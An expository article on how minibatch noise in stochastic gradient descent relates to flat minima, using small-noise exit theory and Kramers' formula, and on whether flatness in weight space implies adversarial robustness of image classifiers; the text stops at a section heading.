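# Small-noise escape theory, the minima SGD selects, and whether flatness gives adversarial robustness

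## SGD, flat minima and adversarial examples

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) is the standard method for training neural networks. A network computes its output from an input, such as the pixels of an image, using a long list of adjustable numbers called weights. Training starts from random weights and changes them step by step to lower the loss, which measures how badly the outputs fit a set of labelled examples. SGD estimates the direction of each step from a small random batch of those examples, so the weights follow a noisy path.

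Many researchers think this noise leads training to flat minima, where the loss barely rises when the weights change slightly. Many also expect networks at flat minima to withstand adversarial examples, which are inputs with tiny changes chosen to cause mistakes. The two beliefs are often stated together, but they are based on different arguments and experiments.

Write θ for the weights, ℓᵢ(θ) for the loss on training example i, and L(θ) for the average loss over the whole training set. One step of SGD is

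θₖ₊₁ = θₖ − η · (1/B) Σ ∇ℓᵢ(θₖ), with the sum running over the B examples in the batch.

The gradient ∇ℓᵢ is the vector of slopes of the loss with respect to each weight. It points uphill, so the minus sign moves the weights downhill. The step size η, or learning rate, sets how far they move. *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning* (Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues, 2016) gives typical batch sizes B of 32 to 512.

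On average over random batches, the batch gradient equals the full gradient ∇L. In any single step the two differ, and Xie, Sato and Sugiyama (2020), in *A Diffusion Theory for Deep Learning Dynamics*, define minibatch noise as exactly this difference. If C is the covariance of the noise from one example, averaging over B examples leaves noise with covariance C/B. The update multiplies that noise by η, so each step adds a random displacement with covariance η²C/B. Now measure time so that one unit equals 1/η steps. In one unit a steady gradient g moves the weights by −g, whatever the step size, while the random displacements add up to a covariance of (1/η) · η²C/B = (η/B)C. The ratio ε = η/B therefore sets the strength of the noise relative to the downhill pull. For small steps and roughly Gaussian noise, a continuous equation approximates the whole process:

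dθ = −∇L dt + √(εC) dW,

where W is Brownian motion, the mathematical model of a random walk in continuous time. Doubling the batch and halving the step size have the same effect on ε.

### Minima, basins and sharpness

The loss of a network with a single weight can be plotted as a curve. If the curve has two valleys with a hill between them, the bottom of each valley is a minimum. The basin of a minimum is the set of starting points from which noiseless gradient descent converges to it, which here is everything on its side of the hilltop. The barrier height ΔL is the loss at the hilltop minus the loss at the minimum. Both valleys share the same hilltop, so the deeper valley has the higher barrier.

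Close to a minimum at θ = a, the loss curve is nearly a parabola, L(θ) ≈ L(a) + ½h(θ − a)², where h is the second derivative, or curvature. Moving the weight 0.1 away from a raises the loss by 0.5 at a sharp minimum with h = 100, but by only 0.005 at a flat one with h = 1. Curvature at the minimum does not determine the height of the surrounding barrier, which strongly affects how long noise takes to carry the weights out of the basin.

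Real networks have millions of weights, so the Hessian H, the matrix of second derivatives of L, replaces h. Its eigenvalues are the curvatures along a set of perpendicular directions. The usual measures of sharpness are the largest eigenvalue and the trace, which is the sum of all the eigenvalues. These measures can rank minima differently. A minimum with one curvature of 100 and a million curvatures of zero has a larger top eigenvalue than a minimum with a million curvatures of 0.001, but a smaller trace (100 against 1,000). In many dimensions, the easiest way out of a basin is through a saddle point, where the loss falls along one direction and rises along the others, instead of over a hilltop.

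### How flat minima became desirable

The idea predates modern deep learning. *Simplifying Neural Nets by Discovering Flat Minima* (Hochreiter and Schmidhuber, 1994) proposed an algorithm that searches for large connected regions of weights where the error stays roughly constant. It argued that a network at a flat minimum takes fewer bits to describe, because its weights can be rounded coarsely without harm, whereas weights at a sharp minimum must be specified to many digits. *Flat Minima* (Hochreiter and Schmidhuber, 1997) developed this argument at length. By the minimum description length principle, a formal version of Occam's razor, a network with a shorter description should generalize better to examples outside the training set.

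Their algorithm put a box around the current weights, with sides as long as possible without changing the outputs too much, and rewarded a large volume as well as a low training error. In one test, they trained ten networks this way and ten by ordinary gradient descent on 200 noisy points that no method could classify with less than 9.27% error. The ordinary networks exceeded that minimum by 1.10 to 1.37 percentage points, and the flat ones by at most 0.25. The flatness came from an explicit term in the objective, not from minibatch noise.

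Keskar and colleagues varied the noise in SGD by changing the batch size. They trained six networks on images and speech, once with batches of 256 examples and once with batches holding a tenth of the training data. Both settings fitted the training data about equally well in most cases, but the large batches lowered test accuracy by 0.2 to 5.3 percentage points. To compare sharpness without computing a Hessian, they searched a small box around each solution for the highest loss. By that measure, the large-batch solutions were roughly 9 to 220 times as sharp as the small-batch ones. Even the large-batch solutions were steep in only a few directions, around 5% of the space, and fairly flat in the rest.

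Their explanation, which is still the common one, is that gradient noise pushes the weights out of sharp basins until they reach a flat one, where the noise is too weak to push them out. Large-batch training has too little noise to leave the basin it starts in. A follow-up experiment is consistent with this. They saved a small-batch run after every epoch (one pass through the data) and continued training from each saved point with large batches. This gave sharp, poorer solutions from early points but flatter, better ones from late enough points, apparently because the small batches had by then found a flat region. However, they inferred from where training ended that the weights had left sharp basins, and did not observe them crossing a barrier. The main runs also used Adam, a variant of SGD that rescales each weight's step.

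Others disputed how much batch size itself mattered. The survey *Large-Scale Deep Learning Optimizations* (2021) describes work that traced the accuracy gap to the smaller number of weight updates in large-batch training. It also describes work that reached batches of 8,192 images on ImageNet, a large image collection, with no loss of accuracy after adjusting the step size. The evidence linking flatness to generalization has also weakened. *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis, 2025) compared networks trained with and without common aids to generalization, such as augmented data. The networks trained with these aids often reached sharper minima and still did better on test data. The comparison used measures of sharpness that, unlike the plain Hessian, do not change when the layers are merely rescaled.

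### Adversarial examples

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues named adversarial examples in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They searched for the smallest change to an image that would make a network assign it a chosen wrong label, and for every image they tried, they found a change that people could hardly see. In one set of altered photographs, the network labeled several unrelated things "ostrich". Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy produced the best-known example in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), using a method that takes much less computation. They moved every pixel value by the same tiny amount, up or down according to the sign of the loss's slope at that pixel, and the network's label changed from "panda" to "gibbon". *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) reproduces the picture with both labels.

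An adversarial perturbation of an input x is a vector δ, with ‖δ‖ ≤ r for some chosen radius r, that makes the network fail on x + δ. The norm ‖·‖ measures the size of the change. The Euclidean norm is the square root of the sum of squared changes, and the maximum norm, written ℓ∞, is the largest change to any single pixel value. A common choice for small images is r = 8/255 in the maximum norm, which lets each colour value, on its scale from 0 to 255, move by up to 8.

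Goodfellow and colleagues used a linear model to explain why such small changes have such large effects. If the output is w·x, the worst perturbation shifts it by r times the sum of the absolute values of w, and that sum grows with the number of pixels. For a 32-by-32 colour image, which has 3,072 values, and weights that all have size m, the worst perturbation at r = 8/255 shifts the output by about 96m. A perturbation of the same size with random signs would typically shift it by less than 2m, which is why random noise is a poor test of robustness. In the experiments of Szegedy and colleagues on handwritten digits, about half the digits were still classified correctly under random noise strong enough to make them hardly readable. Adversarial perturbations with about a sixteenth of that standard deviation reduced accuracy to zero.

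Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test images that a network classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under a stated attack and radius. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, reports both for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. RobustBench measures robust accuracy with AutoAttack, an attack that combines four search methods.

| Network on CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ radius 8/255 | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
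|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-28-10, ordinary training | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| WideResNet-94-16, top of the leaderboard | 93.68% | 73.71% |

The ordinary network classifies nearly 95% of the images correctly without the attack and none correctly under it. The leading network is robust because of adversarial training, which perturbs the training inputs to raise the loss and then trains the network on them. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) reports a higher score, 76.63% at the same radius, for a network with random elements and no adversarial training, tested with a version of AutoAttack adapted to randomness.

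Robust accuracy always depends on the attack, because a failed search does not prove that no harmful perturbation exists. One leaderboard entry falls from 75.28% under AutoAttack to 73.10% under a stronger attack fitted to its design. Robust networks also tend to have lower clean accuracy. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared robust CIFAR-10 networks at this radius with ordinary networks of the same or a similar architecture and found an average drop of 7.6 percentage points.

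### Two spaces, one word

The loss on an example, ℓ(θ, x, y), depends on the weights θ, the input x and the correct label y. Flatness of a minimum describes how the loss responds to changes in θ with the data fixed, while adversarial robustness describes how it responds to changes in x with θ fixed. Flatness is usually an average over the training set, whereas an attack picks the worst direction separately for every image.

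The word "flat" can describe the loss as a function of the input or of the weights. *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* (2026) plots the loss around an input image, calls the surface flat when the loss rises slowly, and links this flatness to robustness. Papers on SGD use "flat" for the loss surface over the weights. *Smoothness Analysis of Adversarial Training* (2021) separates the two lines of work and notes that few studies of adversarial training had looked at weight space.

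In input space the link to robustness is nearly automatic. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, define the goal of robust training as weights that minimize the average of

max ℓ(θ, x + δ, y) over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ r.

Suppose ℓ is the cross-entropy loss, −log of the probability that the network gives to the correct label. If the maximum loss within the allowed radius is below log 2, the correct label always has a probability above one half, so no allowed perturbation can change the answer. Flatness therefore guarantees robustness if it means that the loss stays this low throughout the ball. Small curvature at the image is not enough, because it does little to limit the loss at the edge of the ball, and a steep slope can raise the loss even with no curvature.

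Nothing comparable holds for flatness in the weights. *Interpreting Adversarial Robustness* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2018) compared two networks of the same design, one trained normally and one trained adversarially. Both classified about 90% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. Under attack at radius 8/255, accuracy was 0.0% for the ordinary network and 44.71% for the adversarially trained one. Plots of the loss over the weights showed a wide, flat valley for both, with no obvious difference. Plots over the inputs showed a small, steep valley around the image for the ordinary network and a broad one for the robust network. The paper compared two-dimensional slices by eye for a single pair of networks, and a slice can easily miss the few steep directions that Keskar and colleagues found. Still, the result shows that the loss can look flat in the weights even when the network has no robustness to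 this attack.

Flatness and adversarial robustness may still be connected. Walter, Adilova and colleagues (2025), in *When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness*, point out that a linear model multiplies weights w by inputs x, so for any one input, a change to x has the same effect as some change to w. If that change to w barely raises the loss, so does the change to x. Deep networks are not linear, and an attacker can choose a different perturbation for every image, so inferring robustness to input changes from flatness in the weights requires a separate argument.

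### The two claims

One claim is that minibatch noise drives SGD out of sharp minima during training and leaves it in flat ones. Xie and colleagues make a strong version of this claim, that SGD favours flat minima exponentially. The other claim is that if the loss is flat around a trained network's weights, small changes to the inputs do limited damage.

To argue that the noise in SGD makes networks robust, one must show both that the noise leads SGD to flat minima and that flat minima are robust. Evidence for one claim does not support the other. SGD could select flat minima that are not robust. The CIFAR-10 figures are some evidence for this, since an attack at radius 8/255 completely defeats networks trained in the ordinary way, but they are not conclusive, because sharper minima might fail at still smaller radii. Flat minima could also be robust even if minibatch noise had nothing to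 do with finding them. The noise might be too weak to carry the weights over any barrier during training, and flatness might come from an explicit search like that of Hochreiter and Schmidhuber.

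## How small noise carries a system out of a basin

When noise is weak, the time it needs to push a system out of a basin can be calculated. The theory dates from the late 1960s, when the mathematicians Mark Freidlin and Alexander Wentzell studied how small random disturbances affect systems that would otherwise follow a fixed flow. It is simplest when the noise is equally strong in every direction. The covariance C is then the identity matrix, and the equation for SGD becomes

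dθ = −∇L dt + √ε dW.

Real minibatch noise is stronger in some directions than in others and changes as the weights move. The equal-noise case is still the right starting point because it separates the effect of the barrier from that of the curvature.

### The cost of a path

Without noise, the weights move downhill and stop at the minimum. To escape, they need a run of random kicks that mostly point uphill. *Basic introduction to Freidlin-Wentzell theory* (Yan, 2026) shows how unlikely such a run is. Over a short time Δt, the gradient alone would move the weights by −∇L Δt. If they move with velocity v instead, the noise must have supplied the difference, (v + ∇L)Δt. This noise is Gaussian with variance εΔt in each direction, so the probability density of the required kick is proportional to exp(−|v + ∇L|²Δt/2ε).

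Kicks in separate intervals are independent, so their probabilities multiply and the exponents add up. For a whole path φ(t) running from time 0 to time T, this gives

P(the weights stay close to φ) ≈ exp(−S(φ)/ε), where S(φ) = ½ ∫₀ᵀ |φ̇ + ∇L(φ)|² dt

and φ̇ is the velocity along the path. S(φ) is the action of the path. It is zero if the path follows gradient descent, and it grows with how hard and how long the path runs against the slope. Hovering for a time T at a point where the slope is g, for example, costs ½g²T. Halving ε squares the probability, so a path with a chance of one in a thousand becomes a one-in-a-million path.

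The sign ≈ is weaker here than usual. *Kramers' law* (Berglund, 2011) gives the precise version, which states that ε times the logarithm of the probability tends to minus the action as ε goes to zero. A factor of 50 in front of the exponential would not change this limit. When several paths lead to the same place, only the one with the least action matters in the limit. At ε = 0.01, a path with action 1.0 is already about 485 million times as likely as one with action 1.2.

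### The cheapest way out

The quasi-potential V(θ) is the least action of any path from the minimum θ* to the point θ, however long the path takes. Finding a least-cost path is usually a hard problem, but with equal noise in all directions it takes only a line of algebra. Completing the square gives

|φ̇ + ∇L|² = |φ̇ − ∇L|² + 4 φ̇·∇L.

By the chain rule, φ̇·∇L is the rate at which the loss changes along the path, so its integral is just the total rise in loss. Hence

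S(φ) = ½ ∫ |φ̇ − ∇L|² dt + 2[L(θ) − L(θ*)].

The integral cannot be negative, so every path to θ has an action of at least twice the rise in loss. The integral is zero when φ̇ = +∇L, where the weights climb the gradient at the same speed that gradient descent would move them down it. The path of least action is therefore the gradient-descent path in reverse, and V(θ) = 2[L(θ) − L(θ*)] for every θ in the basin.

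A path's action, which measures how unlikely the noise is to produce it, depends on speed as well as route. At the most likely speed, the action of a climb is twice the rise in loss. Climbing the same path at double or half that speed increases the action to 2.25 times the rise. The faster climb needs stronger noise, and during the slower one the slope pulls the weights back for longer.

Gradient descent slows down as it nears a minimum and never reaches it, so the reversed path takes infinitely long to leave. This makes little practical difference. Yan calculates the least action needed to reach a point in a parabolic valley in a fixed time. If L = ½θ², a path that takes one unit of time needs 16% more action than the infinite-time path, and one that takes two units needs 2% more.

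The minimum action needed to reach the lowest saddle on the edge of the basin is therefore 2ΔL, and rolling down from there into the next basin adds nothing. This minimum does not depend on the length of the climb, the width of the valley or the curvature at the bottom.

### The exit theorem

Let D be a region around the minimum, and let τ be the time at which the weights first leave it. The exit theorem of Freidlin and Wentzell states that, as ε → 0,

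ε log E[τ] → the smallest value of V on the boundary of D.

With equal noise in all directions, that value is 2ΔL, where ΔL is the height of the lowest boundary point above the minimum. The mean exit time therefore grows roughly like exp(2ΔL/ε).

Berglund sketches a proof that divides time into stretches of a fixed length. From anywhere in D, the weights soon fall back close to the minimum, and their chance of escaping in each stretch is about exp(−2ΔL/ε). The stretches are nearly independent attempts, so the average number of attempts is about exp(2ΔL/ε). Failed attempts take up almost all of the exit time, and the successful climb is short. The starting point inside D doesn't affect the limit, because the weights fall back close to the minimum long before they escape.

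For the same reason, the exit time has an exponential distribution when the noise is weak. About 1% of runs leave within a hundredth of the mean exit time, and about 63% leave within the mean exit time itself. If the boundary has a single lowest point, nearly all runs leave close to it.

*Freidlin-Wentzell type exit-time estimates for time-inhomogeneous diffusions and their applications* (Aleksian and Villeneuve, 2025) lists the standard conditions. The region must be bounded and contain a single stable resting point, and noiseless descent from anywhere inside must stay inside and end at that point. On the boundary, the downhill flow must point strictly inward. For gradient descent, the curvature at the minimum must be positive in every direction, and the noise must act in every direction. The paper's own theorem extends the result to drift and noise that vary over time but stay close enough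 to fixed functions.

A complete basin violates one of these conditions, because the flow on its boundary runs along the boundary instead of inward, and stops at the saddle. Berglund avoids this by choosing a region slightly smaller than the basin, with its lowest boundary point close to the saddle. Getting from there to the next minimum takes a negligible share of the total time. The curvature condition is harder to satisfy for neural networks, since even the sharp solutions Keskar and colleagues found were fairly flat in most directions.

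### Kramers' formula

The exit theorem gives the exponent but not the factor that multiplies the exponential. For equal noise, Kramers' formula supplies this prefactor. With a single weight, the mean time to cross from one minimum over a hilltop to the next is

E[τ] ≈ 2π/√(h|hₛ|) · exp(2ΔL/ε),

where h is the curvature at the starting minimum and hₛ, which is negative, is the curvature at the hilltop.

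In one dimension the formula follows from an exact expression for the mean crossing time, which Berglund gives and which in the present notation is

(2/ε) ∬ exp(2[L(z) − L(y)]/ε) dy dz.

For small ε, almost all of the integral comes from y near the minimum and z near the hilltop. Treating the loss as a parabola at both places gives a factor √(πε/h) from the minimum and √(πε/|hₛ|) from the hilltop, and the powers of ε cancel. So the curvature h enters only through the width of the valley floor, where the weights spend most of their time.

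Lelièvre, Le Peutrec and Nectoux (2022), in *Eyring-Kramers exit rates for the overdamped Langevin dynamics*, study the same equation and find a prefactor of π instead of 2π because they measure the time to reach the top of the barrier. From there the weights fall back with probability 1/2, so a full crossing takes twice as long on average.

Suppose both curvatures have size 1, the barrier is ΔL = 0.05 and the noise scale is ε = 0.01. Then 2ΔL/ε = 10, and the exponential factor is about 22,000. The table shows how the crossing time changes when one quantity varies and the others stay fixed.

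| Change | 2ΔL/ε | Mean crossing time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 138,000 |
| Curvature at the minimum × 4 | 10 | 69,000 |
| Barrier height × 2 | 20 | 3.0 billion |
| Noise scale ÷ 2 | 20 | 3.0 billion |

One unit of time is 1/η steps, so at η = 0.1 the first crossing takes about 1.4 million steps. Making the minimum four times as sharp only halves the time, and lowering the barrier by 7% would have the same effect.

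With equal noise in all directions, the exponent depends on the height of the barrier, and curvature enters only through the prefactor. This gives little support to the idea that noise drives the weights out of sharp minima because they are sharp. A sharper minimum can even be harder to leave. In a parabolic valley with curvature h whose walls end at a distance r from the bottom, the barrier is ½hr² and the exponent is hr²/ε, so for a fixed width the escape time grows exponentially with h.

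Ibayashi and Imaizumi (2021), in *Exponential Escape Efficiency of SGD from Sharp Minima in Non-Stationary Regime*, tested the case of equal noise in all directions on a small network with one hidden layer of 5,000 units. They trained it to a minimum, restarted it there many times and counted the steps it took to leave a surrounding region. To change the sharpness without changing the depth, they replaced L(θ) with L(√α θ), which multiplies every curvature by α. In this equal-noise case, the exit time grew exponentially with the depth and with 1/η, and did not depend on sharpness. Kramers' formula predicts that the exit time falls in proportion to 1/α if the region shrinks along with the valley, but a change of that size could be hard to see next to exponential ones.

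With many weights, the formula becomes

E[τ] ≈ (2π/|λₛ|) · √(|det Hₛ| / det H) · exp(2ΔL/ε),

where H and Hₛ are the Hessians at the minimum and at the saddle, and λₛ is the one negative eigenvalue of Hₛ. Henry Eyring and Hendrik Kramers arrived at the formula in the 1930s and 1940, but according to Berglund a full proof came only in 2004. A wide pass, with low curvature across the saddle, shortens the crossing.

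In a large network, this prefactor may change the crossing time substantially. Each direction in which the minimum becomes four times as sharp halves the crossing time, as long as the saddle stays the same. Fifteen such directions shorten it by a factor of about 33,000, more than the factor of 22,000 from the barrier in the example. If the saddle sharpens by the same factor in the same directions, the changes in the two determinants cancel. So the prefactor depends on how much the valley widens or narrows between the minimum and the saddle, not on the sharpness of the minimum alone. The formula breaks down if any curvature at either point is zero, since the prefactor would then be zero or infinite. Berglund shows that in such cases the prefactor depends on higher-order terms of the loss and can vary with ε.

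### SGD as a diffusion

Hu, Li and colleagues (2017) applied this theory to SGD early on, in *On the diffusion approximation of nonconvex stochastic gradient descent*. They first proved that a diffusion follows SGD closely for a fixed time T, which corresponds to T/η steps. Over that period, the average of any sufficiently smooth function of the weights differs between the two by at most a constant times η. They then applied the exit theorem to the diffusion in a small convex region around a minimum, assuming that the noise acts in every direction. They found that η log E[τ] tends to a positive constant, so the number of steps needed to leave the region grows like exp(c/η).

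Saddles are much easier to leave than minima. Hu and colleagues found that the diffusion escapes a saddle in about (1/2γ)(1/η) log(1/η) steps, where γ is the size of the most negative curvature. With γ = 1 and η = 0.01, that is about 230 steps.

They also calculated that, for batches of size B drawn without replacement from N examples, the noise covariance is proportional to 1/B − 1/N, which is zero when the batch is the whole training set. From this they concluded that small batches help SGD escape sharp minima, and they recommended larger batches later in training so that the weights settle in a flat one. Their exit theorem supports the claim about batch size, since more noise means faster exits from any minimum, but it does not establish that sharp minima are easier to leave than flat ones. The constant c depends on the region and the noise as well as on the loss. If the noise is equal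 in all directions and the region is a ball of radius r, the constant (measured against ε) is r² times the smallest curvature, so it increases with that curvature.

In their experiments on handwritten digits, small batches moved the weights further from their starting point than large batches did. This is evidence of faster diffusion, but not of barrier crossing. In a test more directly relevant to the equal-noise model, they added noise of equal strength in all directions to large-batch training and tuned it until the weights travelled about as far as they did with small batches. They concluded that useful noise needs more structure, because the results stayed close to those of ordinary large-batch training.

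### From vanishing noise to a fixed step size

Hu and colleagues acknowledged a gap in their argument. They proved the diffusion approximation only for a fixed time T, but exits take time of order exp(c/η), which exceeds any fixed T once η is small enough. More generally, according to *Uniform-in-Time Weak Error Analysis for Stochastic Gradient Descent Algorithms via Diffusion Approximation* (2019), the approximation error for nonconvex losses grows without bound as time goes to infinity.

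Hu and colleagues point out that a diffusion can approximate SGD with an error of order η under almost any smooth and bounded choice of the noise matrix. Two diffusions with quite different noise can therefore both approximate SGD to that accuracy over a fixed time. Their exit times can still differ exponentially, so closeness over a fixed time is not enough to justify a prediction about rare events.

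The alternative is to skip the diffusion and calculate the probabilities of unlikely paths for the SGD updates themselves. *A weak convergence approach to large deviations for stochastic approximations* (2025) traces this approach back to Freidlin, who derived such results for algorithms with a constant step size over finite time intervals. *What is the long-run distribution of stochastic gradient descent?* (Azizian, Iutzeler and colleagues, 2024) extended the theory to the long-run behaviour of SGD, without requiring Gaussian noise. *The global convergence time of stochastic gradient descent in non-convex landscapes* (2025) uses similar methods to estimate how long SGD takes to get close to a global minimum. The type of noise matters because the exponent depends on more than the covariance. In Yan's example of processes that move in random jumps, a Gaussian model with the same mean and covariance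 greatly underestimates the chance of fast excursions.

Even a theorem about SGD itself describes a limit, while real training uses one particular η. In the worked example, ε log E[τ] tends to 0.1 as the noise vanishes, and Kramers' formula gives 0.118 at ε = 0.01. The difference comes from the prefactor of 2π. An unknown factor of 1,000 in the exit time would add only another 0.07, so the exit theorem cannot be used to estimate the number of steps. It is more informative about trends. If the noise is weak enough (the theorem does not specify a threshold), the logarithm of the exit time should rise linearly with B/η, with slope 2ΔL, and the basin with the higher barrier should take longer to leave.

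At a fixed noise level, the lowest pass may not be the usual way out. Suppose a basin has one pass with 2ΔL/ε = 10 and a hundred passes with 2ΔL/ε = 13, all with the same prefactor. The escape rates add up, so the hundred higher passes together account for five times as many escapes as the lowest one. If ε is halved, the exponents become 20 and 26, and the lowest pass accounts for four times as many escapes as all the others combined. Yan cites a real case from fluid dynamics, where a flow between moving plates becomes turbulent by a route other than the one with the least action.

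Kramers' formula is unreliable when the noise is strong, because it assumes that the weights settle into a local equilibrium inside the basin long before they leave. If ε is as large as 2ΔL, the barrier hardly holds them back, and there is no long escape time for the formula to estimate.

The number of weights, d, matters too. The classical theorems hold d fixed as η goes to zero, so dη also goes to zero. Hu and colleagues give d = 10⁶ and η = 10⁻⁴ as typical values for deep networks, which makes dη equal to 100. They knew of no mathematical theory of escape when η shrinks while dη grows.

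## How minibatch noise makes exit depend on curvature

When noise is equally strong in every direction, the exit time depends mainly on the height of the barrier. Minibatch noise varies with direction because different training examples produce different gradients. It is strongest in the directions where these gradients differ most, and near a minimum these tend to be the directions in which the loss curves most. Several theories of how SGD finds flat minima start from a precise version of this relationship, C ≈ H, where C is the covariance of the noise and H is the Hessian.

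### Why the noise resembles the Hessian

The covariance of the noise from one example is

C = (average of ∇ℓᵢ∇ℓᵢᵀ) − ∇L∇Lᵀ.

At a minimum ∇L is zero, so only the average of ∇ℓᵢ∇ℓᵢᵀ remains. Each entry of ∇ℓᵢ∇ℓᵢᵀ is the product of two slopes of the loss on example i, each with respect to one weight.

The link with curvature comes from statistics. Suppose the loss is the cross-entropy, ℓ = −log p(y), where p(y) is the probability that the network gives to label y. The probabilities of all possible labels add up to one whatever the weights are, so the second derivative of their sum is zero. Writing out that derivative gives

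Σ p(y) ∇ℓ∇ℓᵀ = Σ p(y) ∇²ℓ,

with both sums running over the possible labels. Averaged over the inputs, either side is the Fisher information, which measures how strongly the predicted probabilities respond to changes in the weights. The left side looks like C and the right side looks like H, but both weight the labels by the network's own predictions, while C and H use the labels in the training set. So C ≈ H near a minimum if the training labels occur about as often as the network predicts.

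In a model with a single weight, the average squared slope of the loss matches the curvature at the minimum. The model gives every input the same probability p of having label 1, and the weight is the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)). The slope is p − 1 on examples with label 1 and p on the others, and the curvature is p(1 − p) on all of them. If 90% of the labels are 1, the minimum is at p = 0.9, where the average squared slope is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.81 = 0.09 and the curvature is also 0.09.

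Xie and colleagues compared C with the Hessian H entry by entry for a three-layer network trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They used the eigenvectors of H as coordinates and looked at Hessian entries between 0.0001 and 0.5. In pretrained networks, which are usually close to a minimum, the correlation between the entries reached 0.999. It was especially high in directions of low curvature, and the relation held roughly even for networks with random weights. A high correlation shows only that C is proportional to H, but on Avila, a dataset for identifying the scribes of a medieval bible, they also estimated the constant and found C ≈ 1.004 H.

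### Where the relation fails

The match breaks down when a network fits its training data almost perfectly. Suppose the network gives a probability of 0.99 to the correct label of every training example in a two-class problem. The slope of the loss with respect to the log-odds has size 0.01, which squares to 0.0001. The curvature is 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099, which is 99 times as large. The condition behind C ≈ H fails because the network gives the other label a probability of 0.01, but that label never occurs. The noise is still aligned with the Hessian, but it is about a hundredth of the predicted strength.

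The relation also depends on the scale of the loss. Multiplying the loss by 10 multiplies H by 10 and C by 100, so the two can be equal at most at one scale. The cross-entropy has the right scale because it is the logarithm of a probability. The squared loss ½(f − y)², where f is the network's output, has the right scale only if the mean squared error is about 1.

The argument from the Fisher information is weaker away from a minimum, because a covariance matrix cannot have negative eigenvalues and the Hessian at a saddle has at least one. Xie and colleagues replace each negative eigenvalue with its absolute value, which is a further assumption.

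### The Hamilton–Jacobi equation

If the noise has covariance C, a path is cheap where it needs kicks in noisy directions and expensive where it needs kicks in quiet ones. The action becomes

S(φ) = ½ ∫ (φ̇ + ∇L)ᵀ C⁻¹ (φ̇ + ∇L) dt.

Doubling the noise variance in a direction halves the action of a given push by the noise in that direction. The exit theorem still gives a mean exit time of about exp(V/ε), where V is the minimum of the quasi-potential on the boundary, but the quasi-potential is no longer simply twice the rise in loss.

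Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *Quasi-potential as an implicit regularizer for the loss function*, show that V solves a differential equation. The idea is to look at the last short stretch of a path, which arrives at θ with some velocity v. The least action needed to reach θ is the least action needed to reach the point just before it, plus the cost of the final step, with v chosen to make the total as small as possible. As the step shrinks, this condition becomes

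min over v of [½(v + ∇L)ᵀC⁻¹(v + ∇L) − v·∇V] = 0.

The best velocity is v = C∇V − ∇L. Substituting it gives the Hamilton–Jacobi equation,

½ ∇V·C∇V = ∇L·∇V.

With C equal to the identity, V = 2[L(θ) − L(θ*)] solves it, which recovers the result for equal noise. With a single weight, the equation reduces to V′ = 2L′/C, so

V = 2 ∫ L′(θ)/C(θ) dθ.

As the path climbs the barrier, each small increment of loss adds to the path's action twice the increment divided by the noise variance at that point. This formula is enough to understand most of the published exit laws.

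### Fixed height or fixed width

Now take a quadratic basin, L = L(θ*) + ½(θ − θ*)ᵀH(θ − θ*), with positive curvature in every direction and C = H throughout. The solution is

V(θ) = |θ − θ*|².

The gradient of V is 2(θ − θ*), and both sides of the Hamilton–Jacobi equation equal 2(θ − θ*)ᵀH(θ − θ*). V therefore does not depend on the curvature. In a direction with curvature h, the strength of the slope's pull back toward θ* and the variance of the noise are both proportional to h. A sharper direction has the same balance between pull and noise, but the weights move faster along it.

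Whether sharpness affects the exponent now depends on where the basin ends. Suppose it ends where the loss has risen by ΔL. That boundary is an ellipsoid, and it comes closest to the minimum along the direction with the largest curvature λmax, where the squared distance is 2ΔL/λmax. The exponent is then

2ΔL/(ελmax),

and SGD leaves sharp basins exponentially sooner. Suppose instead that the basin ends at a fixed distance r in every direction. Then the exponent is r²/ε, whatever the curvature.

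The table shows this calculation for a single weight with ε = 0.001. The basin ends either where the loss is 0.005 above its minimum or where the weight is 0.1 away from the minimum. These two edges coincide when the curvature is 1.

| Where the basin ends | Curvature | Exponent, C = H | Exponent, equal noise (C = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss 0.005 above the minimum | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Loss 0.005 above the minimum | 2 | 5 | 10 |
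| Distance 0.1 | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Distance 0.1 | 2 | 10 | 20 |

When C = H and the edge is set at a fixed loss level, doubling the curvature moves the edge in from 0.1 to about 0.071 and reduces the exponential factor from about 22,000 to about 148. If the edge is fixed at 0.1 instead, the exponent stays at 10 and the exit time only halves, because the weights' dynamics run twice as fast. If the noise is the same in both valleys and the width is fixed, the sharper valley takes longer to exit, because its walls are twice as high and its exponential factor is about 22,000 times that of the flatter one.

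Noise that follows the Hessian is therefore not enough to show that SGD leaves sharp minima exponentially sooner. The sharper basins must also be narrower without being much shallower. We can't infer this from the curvature at the bottom, which doesn't determine the shape of the loss further out.

Uneven noise can speed up exits even when the curvature is the same everywhere. In the 2019 paper, Hu and colleagues take the loss θ₁² + θ₂² on a disc of radius 1 and give the noise variances μ and 2 − μ in the two directions, so the total stays at 2. With equal noise, the minimum of V on the edge is 2. With μ = 1.5 it falls to 4/3, because the weights can leave along the noisier direction. At ε = 0.1 the exponents are 20 and 13.3, so the uneven noise shortens the exit time by a factor of nearly 800.

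In a larger basin, the comparison depends on where the basin ends. Suppose there are a hundred weights, one with curvature 100 and the rest with curvature 1. Equal noise with the same total strength as C = H then has variance 1.99 in each direction. If the basin ends at a fixed loss level, the exponent is about 50 times as large under equal noise as under C = H, because C = H concentrates just over half of the total noise in the one steep direction. If the basin ends at a fixed distance, the exponent under equal noise is about half as large, because equal noise can push the weights out along a flat direction, where noise with C = H is weaker.

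The calculation assumes that C is invertible, and Hu and colleagues assume this everywhere. The noise can then be much stronger in some directions than in others, but every direction must have some. If C = H, a direction with zero curvature would have no noise, and any movement along it would have infinite action. Networks with many nearly flat directions are close to this limit.

### The formula of Xie and colleagues

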